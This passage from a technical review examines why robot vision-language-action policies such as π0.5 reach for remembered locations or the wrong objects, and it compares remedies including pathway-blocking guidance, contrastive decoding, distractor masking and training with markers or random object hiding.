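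Zhang and colleagues moved nine objects, one at a time, and measured the attention from each object's name to the image patches showing it. In π0.5, this attention was 6.4 times the average for the image. When the instruction named a different object, attention to the same patches was only 1.3 times the average, so conspicuousness alone does not explain the higher figure. In π0, π0-FAST, SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, attention from the object's own name was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

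All three π models started from PaliGemma, in which attention from the name also goes to the moved object. After training on robot data, but before fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 still had this pattern and the other two had lost it. Fine-tuning on LIBERO therefore did not cause the difference, but the comparison does not show which part of the earlier training did.

Attention is weak evidence that a policy uses what it has located. The weights show where a token gets its information, but the action tokens might not use that information. In the test with new requests, π0.5's attention from the name to the requested object was 4.5 times the average, but the arm reached that object in only two of 200 episodes.

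*Probes*, simple classifiers used to read a fact from a network's internal numbers, have a similar limitation. Jiang and colleagues' probes identified the requested object accurately while the robot went for another one. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports probe accuracy above 99% and places the fault later, in the production of actions. To show that the information affects what the robot does, researchers have to change it or block its path and observe the arm.

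### Blocking the two pathways

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the action tokens through two pathways. In the *image pathway*, the image tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the *direct pathway*, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the camera images or the instruction.

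If the policy had located the moved object but made no use of the information, blocking the image pathway would not change how often it reached the object. These are the results for 200 episodes with swapped objects:

| Blocked pathway | Reached moved object, strict count | Reached moved object, looser count | Closed at training location | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 43 | 119 | 15 |
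| Image | 0 | 6 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 104 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 11 | 86 | 8 |

(Completed tasks can outnumber the strict count because they include the episodes that it leaves out.)

The image pathway was therefore already helping the arm reach the moved object, while the direct pathway was directing it to the training location. The extra reaches gained by blocking the direct pathway almost disappeared when both pathways were blocked, so they too depended on the image pathway. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct pathway. In a larger repeat, it reached the target in 213 of 250 episodes without the image pathway. Either pathway is usually enough in a familiar scene, so a standard test does not reveal the conflict between them.

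The policy never trained with connections missing, so blocking a pathway could disrupt its behavior in general. That could partly explain the drop from 29 reaches to zero, as with the blanked wrist cameras in the humanoid study. The increase to 64 is harder to explain that way, because random damage rarely makes a robot more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the direct pathway by changing the instruction it carried. In a task where the target was the orange juice, they gave the action tokens an instruction for a second object while the image tokens still received the original. The gripper then closed at the second object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes. It never did so when the action tokens received the original instruction or none. This supports the view that the direct pathway carries a remembered location.

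The explanation does not apply to π0. With swapped objects, π0 closed the gripper at the training location in 197 of 200 episodes normally and in 198 with the direct pathway blocked. Blocking the image pathway reduced this to 126, but most of the remaining episodes ended at the suite's other training location. Information about familiar places seems to reach π0's action tokens partly through the image, so blocking the direct pathway cannot remove the shortcut.

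### Where a policy stores the target's location

The direct pathway carries more than the object's name. When Zhang and colleagues blocked only the name's tokens from the action tokens, π0.5 reached the moved object 30 times, about the same as with nothing blocked. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*. They used *activation patching*, which copies some of a network's internal numbers from one run into another to see whether the movement changes.

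Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right and the instruction asks for the apple. In a second run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is on the left in both runs. Copying the early-layer activations for the "banana" token from the second run into the first sends the arm to the right, where the banana is in the first scene. The copied activations therefore carry the object's identity, not its location.

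In another comparison, both runs had the same instruction and only the layout differed. Copying text tokens from later layers of one run into the other moved the reach to the other location, so by those layers the text tokens contained information about where the target was. In π0.5, the image tokens did as well. Blocking only the name's tokens may therefore fail to remove the shortcut, because other text tokens already contain a location. The text tokens have also attended to the image before the action tokens attend to them, so the direct pathway is not purely a store of memories.

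Swann and colleagues tested 13 pairs of objects in two positions, and only at the first moment of each episode. Patching shows that information at a certain place in the network can redirect the arm, but the same information may also exist elsewhere. They also found that the part of the network that produces actions gets most of its useful information from a few layers. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when this part could read only three of the 18 layers, compared with 64 when it could read them all.

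Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, had earlier blocked similar pathways in π0.5 on the original LIBERO tasks:

| Blocked connections | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Action tokens reading text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Image and text tokens reading each other | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |

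The second row matches Zhang and colleagues' result for familiar scenes, except on the long tasks. Blocking the words of the instruction but not the markers around them caused an average loss of 1.3 percentage points across the four suites, compared with about 14 for blocking all the text. Blocking the markers therefore probably caused most of the loss on the long tasks.

The bottom row is close to the scores that Fang, Feng and colleagues measured when they gave π0.5 no instruction, as we would expect with both pathways closed. But on the long tasks, blocking one set of connections gave 0%, while blocking both sets gave 71.5%. A partly disconnected network can do worse than one that gets no instruction, so a failure after blocking does not show that the policy normally relies on the blocked connections alone. OpenVLA failed on every task when its action tokens could not read the text, so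 the division between the pathways also depends on the model's design.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* replaced the cache containing everything that π0.5's action tokens read from the images and instruction with the cache from the start of a different task. The arm ended nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none normally, but it never completed that task. Because the replacement cache included image information, the experiment cannot show whether the arm was reaching for a remembered location or a visible one.

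### Pathway-Separated Guidance

With the direct pathway blocked, the policy still failed to reach most moved objects on the strict count. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed *Pathway-Separated Guidance* (PSG), which also strengthens the image pathway. It needs no training and no outside information about where the object is.

At each of the ten steps in which π0.5 refines random numbers into an action chunk, the network predicts a *velocity* v, the direction and rate at which the numbers should change. PSG computes this velocity three times from the same starting point: with nothing blocked, with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the object names, and with the action tokens unable to read the instruction. Subtraction gives the effect of each pathway:

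v_g = v − (velocity with the image pathway blocked)

v_d = v − (velocity with the direct pathway blocked)

The system then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d.

The number a sets how much to amplify the image pathway, and b sets how much of the direct pathway's effect to remove. Setting both to zero restores the ordinary policy. Zhang and colleagues used a = 5 and b = 1, which reduces the formula to the velocity with the direct pathway blocked, plus five times v_g. PSG applies this correction to the hand's movement but not to the gripper's opening and closing.

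An invented example that treats velocities as simple movements shows why Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) cannot do the same. The object was on the right in training and is now on the left. The ordinary policy moves the hand 4 cm right. With the image pathway blocked, the hand would move 5 cm right, so that pathway contributes 1 cm left. With the direct pathway blocked, the hand would move 1 cm right, so that pathway contributes 3 cm right. PSG adds 5 cm left and removes the direct pathway's 3 cm right, so the hand moves 4 cm left.

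CAG amplifies the whole effect of the instruction by a single weight, so it cannot strengthen one pathway while weakening the other. If the two contributions add up, that effect is 2 cm to the right, and the policy would move 2 cm to the right without any instruction. With CAG's usual weight of 1.5, the hand moves 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5 cm to the right, further towards the wrong place.

This happened with the alphabet soup. After the soup was moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 episodes without CAG, but in only five with it. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which stood where the soup had been during training. For the orange juice, however, CAG raised the number of reaches from 14 to 47.

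| Test | Measure | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, objects swapped | Reached target | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO-Object, objects swapped | Success | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Three suites, objects moved | Success | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Three suites, new requests | Success | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| LIBERO-CF, without the long tasks | Success | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
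| LIBERO-Plus, changed layout | Success | 85.8% | 75.9% | 82.5% |
| Original LIBERO tasks | Success | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

PSG lowers performance by 1.5 percentage points on the original tasks and 3.3 on LIBERO-Plus layouts. It also raises the time to compute each action chunk from about 0.16 seconds to 0.25, slightly more than CAG does. Both corrections contribute to the gain. In 200 episodes with swapped objects, the ordinary policy reached the target 42 times. Amplifying the image pathway alone raised this to 89, removing the direct effect alone to 75, and doing both to 105.

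The researchers chose a and b using 11 tasks that were also part of the evaluation, which could inflate the results. Most of the improvement remained in the LIBERO-Object episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used to choose a and b, where reaches rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%.

### When guidance has little to amplify

Results for individual objects differed widely from the averages. With PSG, π0.5 went from never reaching the moved milk to reaching it in 46 of 50 episodes, but it still never reached the barbecue sauce, ketchup or salad dressing. Attention from the name "BBQ sauce" did not favour the sauce over other objects, so the image pathway had no reliable target to strengthen. PSG produced only six reaches in 500 episodes with π0, whose attention from an object's name does not follow the object when it is moved.

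Distance matters too. In a separate set of scenes, Zhang and colleagues moved LIBERO-Object items to new places:

| Distance from training location | Reached by π0.5 | Reached with PSG |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 179 of 200 | 196 of 200 |
| 20–30 cm | 16 of 143 | 67 of 143 |
| Over 30 cm | 0 of 246 | 17 of 246 |

The action tokens attend to an object mainly when the gripper is near it, which fits the idea that visual corrections come too late in the reach to help with a distant object.

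With PSG, the robot reached the moved orange juice in all 50 episodes but completed the task in only seven. In LIBERO-Goal scenes with targets more than 30 cm from their usual places, the researchers replaced v_g with a push in the object's true direction. Reaches rose from 50% with PSG to 81%, but success rose only from 13% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues argue that failing to reach a moved object doesn't necessarily mean the policy lacks the skill to handle it. That is true for the milk, but at these larger distances the policy often couldn't complete the task even when the hand reached the object.

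Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests on variations of LIBERO with one simulated robot arm, so it is unknown how well PSG works on a real robot. RSS, a method that includes further training of π0.5, did better than PSG on the swapped LIBERO-Object tasks, with 78.8% of targets reached and a 54.8% success rate.

Changing the training demonstrations can weaken the shortcut. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* proposes adding scenes where the same instruction requires a different movement, so that the policy cannot choose a movement from the instruction alone. Mirroring existing LIBERO scenes and training on each demonstration together with its mirrored version raised π0.5's average success after position swaps from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations in each case, success with objects in unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

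The new scenes also have to look different from the old ones. Mirroring LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The same instruction could now call for either of two movements, and the policy could not tell from the image which one to make. Mirroring from left to right instead, or also shifting the objects, restored performance on the original tasks.

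## Wrong-object grasps among clutter and look-alike objects

When several objects are on the table, it can be hard to tell why a policy took the wrong one. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* includes a simpler test with only one object. The experimenters placed ketchup, mustard, a bag of coffee or a bottle of olive oil in front of a real robot arm, then asked it to put one of the four in a bin. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the requested object was absent and the robot should have left the visible one alone. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 each had 20 trials per combination, and they still picked up the wrong object at high rates in almost every mismatched pair, often above 75%. In another test with 100 trials per policy, π0.5 refrained from grasping in at most about 40% of trials, and the other VLAs in 10–15%.

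The paper attributes this to the training objective, which rewards accurate movements and lets the vision-language model's link between words and images decay. The demonstrations suggest a simpler explanation, because all 2,000 of them (250 for each of eight groceries) showed a single object that the instruction named correctly. The rule "pick up whatever is there" fits every one, so the policy could learn them without using the name. The demonstrations also included no examples of the arm staying still when given an instruction, a gap that also affects LIBERO-PRO's test with a missing object. The absent-target test therefore shows that the name had little control over whether the robot grasped, but not whether the name could influence a choice between two objects.

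In further trials, the experimenters added up to seven other objects, so the policies had to choose. Success rates for all the policies fell from at least 80% with the target alone to below 10% as objects were added. Wrong choices cannot explain the whole drop, because a policy that ignored the target's name but grasped reliably would succeed about 20% of the time in scenes with five unfamiliar objects, and π0 succeeded only 11% of the time. π0 had trained on nearly empty tables, so it probably also had trouble reaching and grasping in clutter.

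### Wrong choices with the handling skill intact

*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored each stage of the movement separately. The policy was ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which receives images and joint readings but no instruction. It learned two simulated tasks from 100 uncluttered demonstrations each. In the first, the arm moved an object to a fixed container, and in the second, the container's position also varied. The tests added objects or containers that shared the right one's colour, its shape or neither.

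Without these additions, ACT succeeded in 98.5% of trials on the first task and 99.7% on the second. On the second task, adding three objects of the target's colour cut the rate of picking the right object to 39.2%. Once the arm had picked the right object, it lifted it 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the right shape instead, the arm picked the right object in 97.5% of trials but, after lifting it, placed it correctly only 33.9% of the time.

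Chavan and colleagues conclude that much of the performance loss came from choosing the wrong item, since the policy could still handle objects well. The high lifting and placing rates support this, although they cover only trials where the arm had already picked the right object, which may have been the easier ones. ACT was so easy to mislead because it was trained with one object on the table. Colour or shape alone was enough to find that object, so the policy never had to combine the two.

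On a real UR3e arm, ACT succeeded in 17 of 20 uncluttered trials on the first task and 16 of 20 on the second. With a mixture of distractors, it failed all 40 trials, while a version trained on images with distractors pasted in, and given a picture of the target, succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on the first task and 12 of 20 on the second.

Chavan and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 231 demonstrations of a procedure for handling medical instruments. In two of the five steps tested, the correct destination depended on the instrument's condition, shown by a visible stand-in for contamination. During training, a coloured highlight marked the destination. In these two steps, the policy chose correctly in all ten trials with the highlight and in five of ten without it. It completed all 15 trials of the other three steps with or without the highlight.

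Here too, the policy handled the object well but made the wrong choice. This is weak evidence of causal confusion, because the instruction asked for the "highlighted" destination, and removing the highlight removed the most direct information about where to go. Another version of the policy also scored ten out of ten, but its instruction named the left or right destination.

In a much larger test, *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots. Each scene in the simulator's block tasks has one fixed goal, so during training the policies never need the instruction to choose between objects. In 11 new scenes where they did need it, the policies moved a distractor more than 5 cm in 84.6% of failed trials. An accidental knock could also move a distractor that far, but gripper records show that the robot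 had usually grasped something other than the target.

The researchers then replayed each of 1,000 starting scenes, naming a different object each time. Ten policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of the scenes, although choosing at random would have achieved 16%. Scoring below chance suggests that the policies had a fixed preference for certain objects. With two objects, choosing at random satisfies both instructions a quarter of the time, but a robot that always takes the same object never does. The policies behaved the same way in their original training tasks, so unfamiliar scenes were not the cause. The requests were also achievable, because an agent built on GPT-6 followed every instruction in 88% of the scenes.

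### Colour, size and resemblance

If a policy favours the same object among several candidates whatever the instruction, its choice must depend on something else, possibly how conspicuous the object is. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes real-robot trials with colourful distractors scattered over the table. A policy with a wrist camera often reached for the largest or most distinctive object in view. Once it began reaching, the camera lost sight of the real target, so the policy could not correct itself.

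Policies also grasp the wrong object because it resembles the target. In *Distracted Robot* (2025), grasping a distractor was a common reason for failing to reach the target, and π0 was especially prone to confusing objects. But resemblance did not explain some failures in clutter. In one trial the robot passed over the can of 7UP it was supposed to take, and in another it kept grasping and releasing a can of Pepsi without lifting it.

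The effect of colour is hard to separate from that of other differences between two objects. Recolouring the target hardly affected success in LIBERO-PRO, but the target was still in its usual place, so a policy could find it without using its colour. *ManiUnit* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner design for household pick-up tasks. It changes only the target's colour and keeps the object, the instruction and the robot's starting pose the same. A separate version adds a nearby distractor. This design can show whether a new colour disrupts the grasp, but not whether a distractor of the same colour attracts the gripper.

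*Veo-Act* (2026) uses such distractors, including a red cube beside a tomato and a green cube beside a green pepper, with 30 trials per condition. Its comparison scenes have no distractor, so a difference in results could come from the cube's colour or just from its presence. Testing a cube of another colour in the same place would separate these effects.

*ManipScope* separates the effects of colour and position by swapping a red and a blue object and asking for each colour in both arrangements. A policy that tends to reach for one position grasps whichever object is there, regardless of the colour requested. Two policies followed the colour instructions despite having the same training data as the others, so the data alone did not determine the outcome.

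None of these designs measures how much a shared colour alone affects which object the robot grasps. Chavan and colleagues come closest, because they compare distractors that share the target's colour with others that share its shape. In their scenes, colour mattered more than shape for choosing an object, but less for choosing a container. They caution that this ranking applies only to the items they used, since they did not test every combination of colour and shape.

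Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, found that in cluttered scenes the arm often made a plausible grasp that landed slightly to one side of the target or on the wrong object. When they asked for the three of diamonds from a set of playing cards, π0 and π0.5 took other cards. The researchers treat both kinds of error as failures to link the instruction to one particular object. That explanation fits the card errors, but a grasp that lands slightly to one side may just be an ordinary miss. The paper's examples do not show how common each error was.

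### Predicting with and without the target

One family of remedies leaves the policy's ordinary input alone and makes a second prediction from an altered image. *Policy Contrastive Decoding* (PCD), from Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, does this without any further training. First, a person or an object detector called Grounding DINO marks the target in the opening camera image. A tracking program, SAM 2, follows it through later images, and a third program erases it and fills in the background. At each step, the policy predicts action probabilities from the original image (p) and from the image without the target (p̂). PCD combines them as

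new probability = p × (p / p̂)^α ÷ C,

where α sets the strength of the correction and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 0, the policy is unchanged.

Suppose that the instruction asks for a mug, but the policy tends to reach for a jar. These probabilities are invented:

| Prediction | Towards the mug | Towards the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 40% | 60% |
| Mug erased | 10% | 90% |
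| PCD with α = 0.2 | 49% | 51% |
| PCD with α = 1 | 80% | 20% |

Erasing the mug makes the policy four times less likely to reach towards it, so that reach counts as a response to the mug and PCD strengthens it. The policy still tends to reach towards the jar when the mug is gone, so PCD weakens that tendency. If erasing the mug did not change the prediction, PCD would have no difference to amplify. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) has the same limit.

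A diffusion policy produces sample actions instead of probabilities, so PCD draws 24 samples and smooths them into a probability curve for each part of the action, such as sideways or forward movement. It treats these parts as independent, which could be a problem when there are two good routes. If half the samples go left and forward and the other half go right and back, PCD would also assign a high probability to moving left and back.

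On nine simulated tasks, using Grounding DINO to mark the targets, PCD raised average success from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo, an older policy, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. Wu and colleagues report these as relative gains of 50.6%, 29.7% and 8.9%. Their headline gain of 108% for π0 on six real-robot tasks is also relative. On one of those tasks, stacking cubes, the number of successes doubled from one in 20 trials to two in 20.

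However, Octo's success rate at closing a drawer fell from 31% to 21%, and successful trials on the real robot took 24% longer on average. These tests scored only success, so they do not show how much of the improvement on other tasks came from fewer wrong-object grasps.

*Target-Agnostic Guidance* (TAG), the method that Zhou, Zhan and colleagues propose, applies a similar correction to the velocities with which π0 and π0.5 refine an action chunk:

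guided velocity = v(altered image) + w × (v(original image) − v(altered image)).

This is CAG's formula with the image changed instead of the instruction. PCD also has this form if we replace the velocities with log-probabilities and set w = 1 + α. The best values of w are similar too. PCD worked best on π0 with α = 0.2, or w = 1.2, and TAG scored highest on LIBERO with w = 1.25.

The methods differ in what they remove. During TAG's training, the policy receives an image with the target erased 10% of the time. When the robot is running, the altered image is instead either a fixed picture of the background, without the arm or any movable objects, or a plain black frame. TAG therefore doesn't need to find the target. But if the altered image also lacks the distractor, the difference between the two predictions includes the distractor's influence, and TAG amplifies it along with the target's.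 For example, if a policy moves 2 cm towards the jar with the original image and stays still with the black one, a weight of 1.5 would send it 3 cm towards the jar.

The results also leave doubt about how TAG helps:

| Benchmark | π0.5 | With TAG, background image | With TAG, black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 95.2% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus, changed layout | 85.5% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
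| VLABench, selection tasks | 29.4% | 55.4% | 48.6% |

On LIBERO, the retrained policy scored 97.05% with the guidance switched off (w = 1), so most of the gain there seems to come from the changed training. On LIBERO-Plus, TAG made little difference to performance under layout changes, which include added objects. The strongest evidence that TAG helps with look-alikes is from VLABench, a simulated benchmark whose tasks include choosing playing cards and mahjong tiles. Average success there nearly doubled, although the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the individual tasks.

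Zhou, Zhan and colleagues also tried erasing the target from every new camera image. Success on LIBERO-Long fell from 97.0% to 13.8%. They attribute the drop to small flaws in the edited images that varied from frame to frame and accumulated over long tasks. PCD also edits every frame but still improved its policies, so frame-by-frame editing doesn't always cause such a drop, but the quality of the edits matters.

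### Removing everything except the target

Another approach is to remove the distractors before the policy receives the image. The system in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models*, called OBEYED-VLA, works in five steps:

1. A segmentation network outlines every object in the main and wrist camera images.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, reads the instruction and lists the objects it involves, such as the ketchup and the bin.
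3. The system prints a number on each outline in the main image, and Qwen3-VL chooses the numbers that match the list. This happens once, at the start of the trial.
4. Qwen3-VL receives cut-out pictures of the chosen objects and finds the same objects in the wrist image.
5. The system blacks out everything else and replaces the remaining colours with estimated depth. The policy acts on these depth images.

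The policy has to train on depth images as well, but it needs no cluttered demonstrations. With π0, the experimenters removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Input to π0 | Clutter, familiar objects | Choosing by position in a row of three | Clutter, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Masked colour images, each view handled separately | 71% | 37% | 57% |
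| Masked colour images, wrist view matched to main view | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| Masked depth images, wrist view matched to main view | 85% | 73% | 78% |

Masking produced most of the improvement in cluttered scenes. Depth mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, where the robot could not rely on familiar colours and textures. With the full system, the robot also refrained from grasping in about 95% of trials where the requested object was absent.

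Masking does not teach the policy to use the object's name, because the policy still learns from demonstrations with one object, and "pick up whatever is there" fits them all. The rule works when the system removes the other objects from the image. If the requested object is absent, the image contains nothing to pick up.

With the extra steps, one π0 cycle takes 0.78 seconds, of which the policy accounts for 0.15. Running the depth estimate in parallel and calling Qwen3-VL again only when the visible objects change shortens a trial from 34.3 seconds to 29.8, compared with 26.5 for π0 alone. An earlier method, BYOVLA, paints out only the distractors that affect the policy's prediction. It has to run the policy again for each candidate region, which *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models* considers too slow for real-time control.

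*LENS* (Liao, Holladay et al., 2026) uses a simpler procedure that requires no retraining. GPT-4o receives an overhead image and the goal, then lists the relevant objects. Other programs locate the remaining objects and paint them out, and π0.5 acts on the edited image. The GPT-4o query takes about 1.8 seconds.

To test this, Liao and colleagues added extra bowls to LIBERO-Spatial. Success fell from 85% to 50%, and LENS raised it to 69%, recovering about half of the loss. The simulator supplied perfect outlines of the objects in this test. A real robot had to pick one plush fruit from a cluttered scene without perfect outlines, and LENS raised its successes from 2 to 18 in 40 trials. Success with LENS ranged from three in ten for the pear and the banana to seven in ten for the apple.

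| Method | What it removes during a trial | Further training | Reported gain | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | The target, for a second prediction | None | π0: 63.9% to 69.6% on nine simulated tasks | 24% longer real-robot trials |
| TAG | All movable objects or the whole image, for a second prediction | With the target erased from some images | π0.5: 29.4% to 55.4% on VLABench | A second prediction at each refinement step |
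| OBEYED-VLA | Everything but the objects in the instruction | On masked depth images | π0: 11% to 78% with unfamiliar objects | About 13% longer trials after speed-ups |
| LENS | Objects judged irrelevant | None | π0.5: 50% to 69% in simulation | A query of about 1.8 seconds, plus image editing |

The gains were measured on different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. OBEYED-VLA's improvement is the largest partly because its baseline was trained only on single objects.

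### When the detector chooses the wrong object

PCD, OBEYED-VLA and LENS all rely on another program to identify the right object, so its mistakes affect the robot too. In the example with the mug and the jar, suppose the detector mistakes the jar for the mug, and PCD erases the jar. Without the jar in the image, the policy might give the mug 80% and the jar 20%. With α = 1, PCD would then raise the probability of reaching for the jar from 60% to 90%. With masking, the mug would disappear from the image, and the policy would have only the jar to grasp.

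Chavan and colleagues measured this kind of error in a version of their policy that receives a small picture of the target but no information about its position. When they replaced a picture of the correct cup with one of another cup, the policy followed the picture, and the rate at which the robot chose the wrong cup rose from 0–1% to 35–91%.

Look-alikes and requests based on position are hard for detectors too. When OBEYED-VLA identified objects separately in each camera view instead of matching the two views, success at choosing from a row of three fell from 73% to 43%. The model tended to choose conspicuous but incorrect regions, like the wrist-camera policy in *EyeRobot 2.0*. OBEYED-VLA's segmentation can also merge two neighbouring objects in dense clutter. In one LENS scene, an ambiguous instruction led GPT-4o to keep a second possible destination in the image. With other kinds of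 robot controller, LENS can query GPT-4o again after a failure, but with π0.5 it queries only once, so the mistake lasts for the whole trial.

The detector does not always limit performance. In PCD's simulated tasks, OpenVLA did slightly better with Grounding DINO's choices (25.3%) than when people marked the target with a point (24.4%) or a box (22.9%). But a Coke can or an aubergine is easier to find than the right bowl among several identical ones. Even when the target is chosen correctly, the policy must still carry out the grasp. In a small *ManipScope* trial, an agent selected the target and a learned policy performed the movement, but this only partly restored the robot's ability to follow instructions.

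## Training methods that mark which features matter

Run-time masking works only if a detector finds the right object in every trial. Training can use the same information instead, while a person is there to supply or check it. Dai and colleagues do this with CIVIL, which they motivate with the example of the cup beside the bowl. A teacher marks the relevant objects during the demonstrations, and the trained robot works from ordinary camera images.

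### What the demonstrations leave open

Dai and colleagues use linear policies to argue for the extra information. Each row of a matrix Z holds one recorded observation, and the same row of U holds the demonstrated action. The policy turns observations into features with a matrix ψ, then features into actions with a matrix θ. A perfect fit means Zψθ = U, so the demonstrations constrain only the product W = ψθ. Many choices of features give the same W, and therefore the same actions, so this ambiguity does no harm as long as only one W fits.

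The trouble starts when one input can be calculated from the others, as when the bowl always stands the same distance from the cup. There is then a non-zero matrix V for which ZV = 0, and W + V fits every demonstration as well as W does:

Z(W + V) = ZW + ZV = U.

In the cup-and-bowl example, adding V moves weight from the cup to the bowl, and ZV stops being zero once someone moves the bowl.

Dai and colleagues also claim that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features, *d*, but their formulas don't support this. They give each learned weight a variance of σ²/(*N*s²), which doesn't depend on *d*. Here σ² is the variance of the teacher's errors, s² is the variance of each feature and *N* is the number of samples. The expected squared error of the predicted action is *d*σ²/*N*, so the data needed grows in proportion to *d*. A compact set of features still saves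 demonstrations, but far fewer than the claim implies.

### Markers, spoken prompts and play data

Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small markers on the objects that matter, such as the cup and the coffee machine. Each marker has a printed pattern that lets a camera measure its position and orientation. While steering the arm, the teacher also names what matters aloud. Speech can cover things that a marker cannot measure, such as whether a light on the machine is on. A segmentation program called DEVA then finds the named objects in the recorded images, and another program paints out the markers so that the policy cannot learn to depend on them.

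Training has two phases. In the first, the system blacks out everything except the marked and named objects, and an *encoder* turns the masked image into a short list of features. Some of these features have to match the recorded marker positions. The others have no labels and come to encode whatever helps predict the demonstrated action. The loss is the sum of the action error and the marker-position error.

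In the second phase, a new encoder receives the full image and learns to produce the features the first encoder extracted from the masked version. The robot runs this new encoder, so it needs no markers, prompts or detector when it works alone.

The second phase can bring back the original problem, because the full image includes the bowl again. If the bowl stood beside the cup in every recording, the new encoder could calculate the cup's position from the bowl and still match its targets perfectly. The marker on the cup does not prevent this, since its position is just as predictable from the bowl. Protection has to come from what Dai and colleagues call *play data*, optional recordings of new arrangements with marker positions and prompts but no demonstrated actions. These take less work to collect than demonstrations because nobody has to perform the task, and they can show the cup without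 the bowl next to it, which the markers alone cannot do.

### Tests on a robot arm and with ten teachers

Dai and colleagues first tested CIVIL in CALVIN, a simulated workbench with a robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up a red block that stood on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations, never in the middle. After training on 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. On the familiar sides, CIVIL succeeded in over 80% of trials and the others in over 50%. But CIVIL had also trained on an equal amount of play data from randomly arranged scenes, with the block's position labelled, and part of its lead in the middle may come from those labels.

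On a real Franka arm, the researchers deliberately added misleading cues to four kitchen tasks. For example, a tomato can was always present when the demonstrator stirred vegetables, and a sauce bottle was always present when the demonstrator scooped meat. With 20 demonstrations per task (ten for pressing a button), CIVIL did better than two other methods on all four tasks.

One of the two, Task-VIOLA, also received the teacher's choice of relevant objects, but it had to segment them while the robot was running. On every task, it succeeded in fewer than 15% of trials. The segmentation often failed once the gripper touched the object, which is a good reason to use segmentation programs only in training. Task-VIOLA also received features from the unmasked image, which may have contributed to its low score.

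In the user study, ten students taught the arm to carry a cup to a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and speech and another five to give ordinary demonstrations. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds. The students averaged about nine demonstrations with the extra inputs and 11 without. Dai and colleagues then trained both methods on about seven minutes of pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in just over 77% of trials (roughly 21 of 27) and behavioural cloning in about 40% (roughly 11 of 27). The students rated the markers and prompts as intuitive, though eight of the ten had worked with robots before.

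The cloned policy failed to pick up the cup in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL, but causal confusion probably does not explain this gap. The cup always started in the same place, and the other objects were placed at random, so they could not have been a reliable cue. The marker positions may instead have taught the robot to grasp more precisely. Dai and colleagues did not test markers, masks and play data separately, so how much each contributed to the gain is unknown.

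### Random hiding and the demonstrator's gaze

An older method, OREO, needs no extra input from the teacher. Introduced by Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, it hides whole objects at random during training. A network first divides each image into a grid and matches every cell to the nearest of 512 learned prototypes. Cells with the same prototype usually show the same kind of thing, such as the paddles in Pong. For each training image, OREO selects each prototype with a probability of one half and hides all the cells that match it. A policy that relies on one object loses its cue about half the time, so it must also learn from the rest of the screen.

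Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, the average score was 73.2% with ordinary cloning and 105.6% with OREO. Hiding random units instead of whole objects raised the average to only 79.0%. The median score improved less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of OREO's gain. Training took six hours instead of three.

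OREO did worse than behavioral cloning on two games, Asterix and Breakout. It has no information about which objects matter, so it is as likely to hide the ball as it is to hide the action printed on the screen.

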